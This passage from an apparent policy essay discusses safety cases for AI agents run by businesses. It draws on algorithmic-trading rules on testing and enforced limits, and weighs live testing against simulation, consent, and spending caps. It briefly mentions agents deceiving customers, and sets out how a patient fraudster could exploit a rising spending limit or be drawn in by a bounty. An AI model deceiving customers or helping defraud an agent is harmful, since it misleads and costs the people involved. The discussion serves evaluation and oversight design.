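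These rules are a good precedent for combining simulation with limits, because a firm has to test its algorithm in a separate environment and set limits however well it did there. They are a weaker precedent for raising limits in stages, because Article 8 doesn't require the limits to start low or to rise only as evidence comes in. The stress tests also check for volume rather than deception, so a system that can process twice its usual number of orders may still trade with a swindler.

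ESMA acknowledges that the rules also don't specifically address AI, but it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The law firm CMS says in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable.

Compliance has been uneven. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* describes a review of ten trading firms by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Most of the firms understood their obligations well, but the regulator found shortcomings in areas including testing and deployment. ESMA carried out its own review after a flash crash hit the Nordic markets in 2022, more than four years after the rules began to apply. It found that most firms had limits on their orders, but the limits were not always robust. A limit supports a safety case only to the extent that it is enforced, and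 a vending company has no regulator to check its enforcement.

### Consent, small stakes and better simulators

Live testing exposes people who never agreed to it, which was Willison's complaint about the Stockholm café's dealings with the police and its suppliers. A company can reply that any deployment exposes the public, and that 300 closely checked conversations are better for customers than 20,000 unchecked ones. It can also tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent, offer them a person instead, and compensate anyone the agent misleads. An employee could read each message before it goes out, which would let the company count attempted deceptions without any customer being deceived.

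That reply is only partly convincing. It assumes the company will deploy the agent anyway, when it could decide not to. Customers who choose to talk to an agent may be more patient than those who ask for a person, so asking for consent can make the sample less representative. And nobody can ask everyone the agent might contact, as the café showed. The company should at least try to answer each question in simulation first, then use live tests only for the questions that remain, and only where it can put right any harm they cause.

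Another objection is that small stakes may not attract serious attackers. Suppose a fraud costs $3,000 to set up, including a fake company and convincing paperwork. If the agent's limit is $500 a day and staff stop fraud within five days, a thief can take at most $2,500, so the fraud isn't worth attempting. At a limit of $2,000 a day, the thief can take up to $10,000. A clean record at the lower limit is therefore no evidence of how the agent would handle this fraud at the higher one. A patient thief might deliver honestly for months while waiting for the company to raise the limit.

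The company could offer a $10,000 reward to anyone who can defraud the agent at the lower limit, which gives attackers the same incentive early and under supervision. This would probably attract some skilled people, but they would have to obey the law and the terms of the reward, so they would be unlikely to bribe an employee or spend a year building trust. The argument from the enforced cap avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that attackers will stay away. The objection is more damaging to claims about harms that no cap covers, because the company has only its record as evidence for them.

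Even as simulators improve, a company that claims to have closed the gap will need live cases to show that it has, though it may need fewer each time. This answers the most optimistic objection, which is that better simulators will close the gap and make live tests unnecessary. A designer who has read *SimVerity* could add a realistic delay to the simulated lamp, and many of the 42 failures would then appear in simulation. But the designer would know about that delay only because somebody had pointed a camera at a real lamp. Comparing the two simulators had not revealed it, because they agreed with each other.

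The objection may turn out to be right for routine claims about familiar shops. Zhan and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2026), who forecast how often a language model will fail by simulating its deployment from earlier traffic. A chain with 10,000 shops would have a great deal of earlier traffic. When it opened another shop with the same agent, a simulator built on those records might predict late deliveries and ordinary complaints so well that a few weeks of live checks would be enough. The same records would be a poorer guide to fraud after the chain switched to a new model, because thieves would not yet have had a chance to study it.
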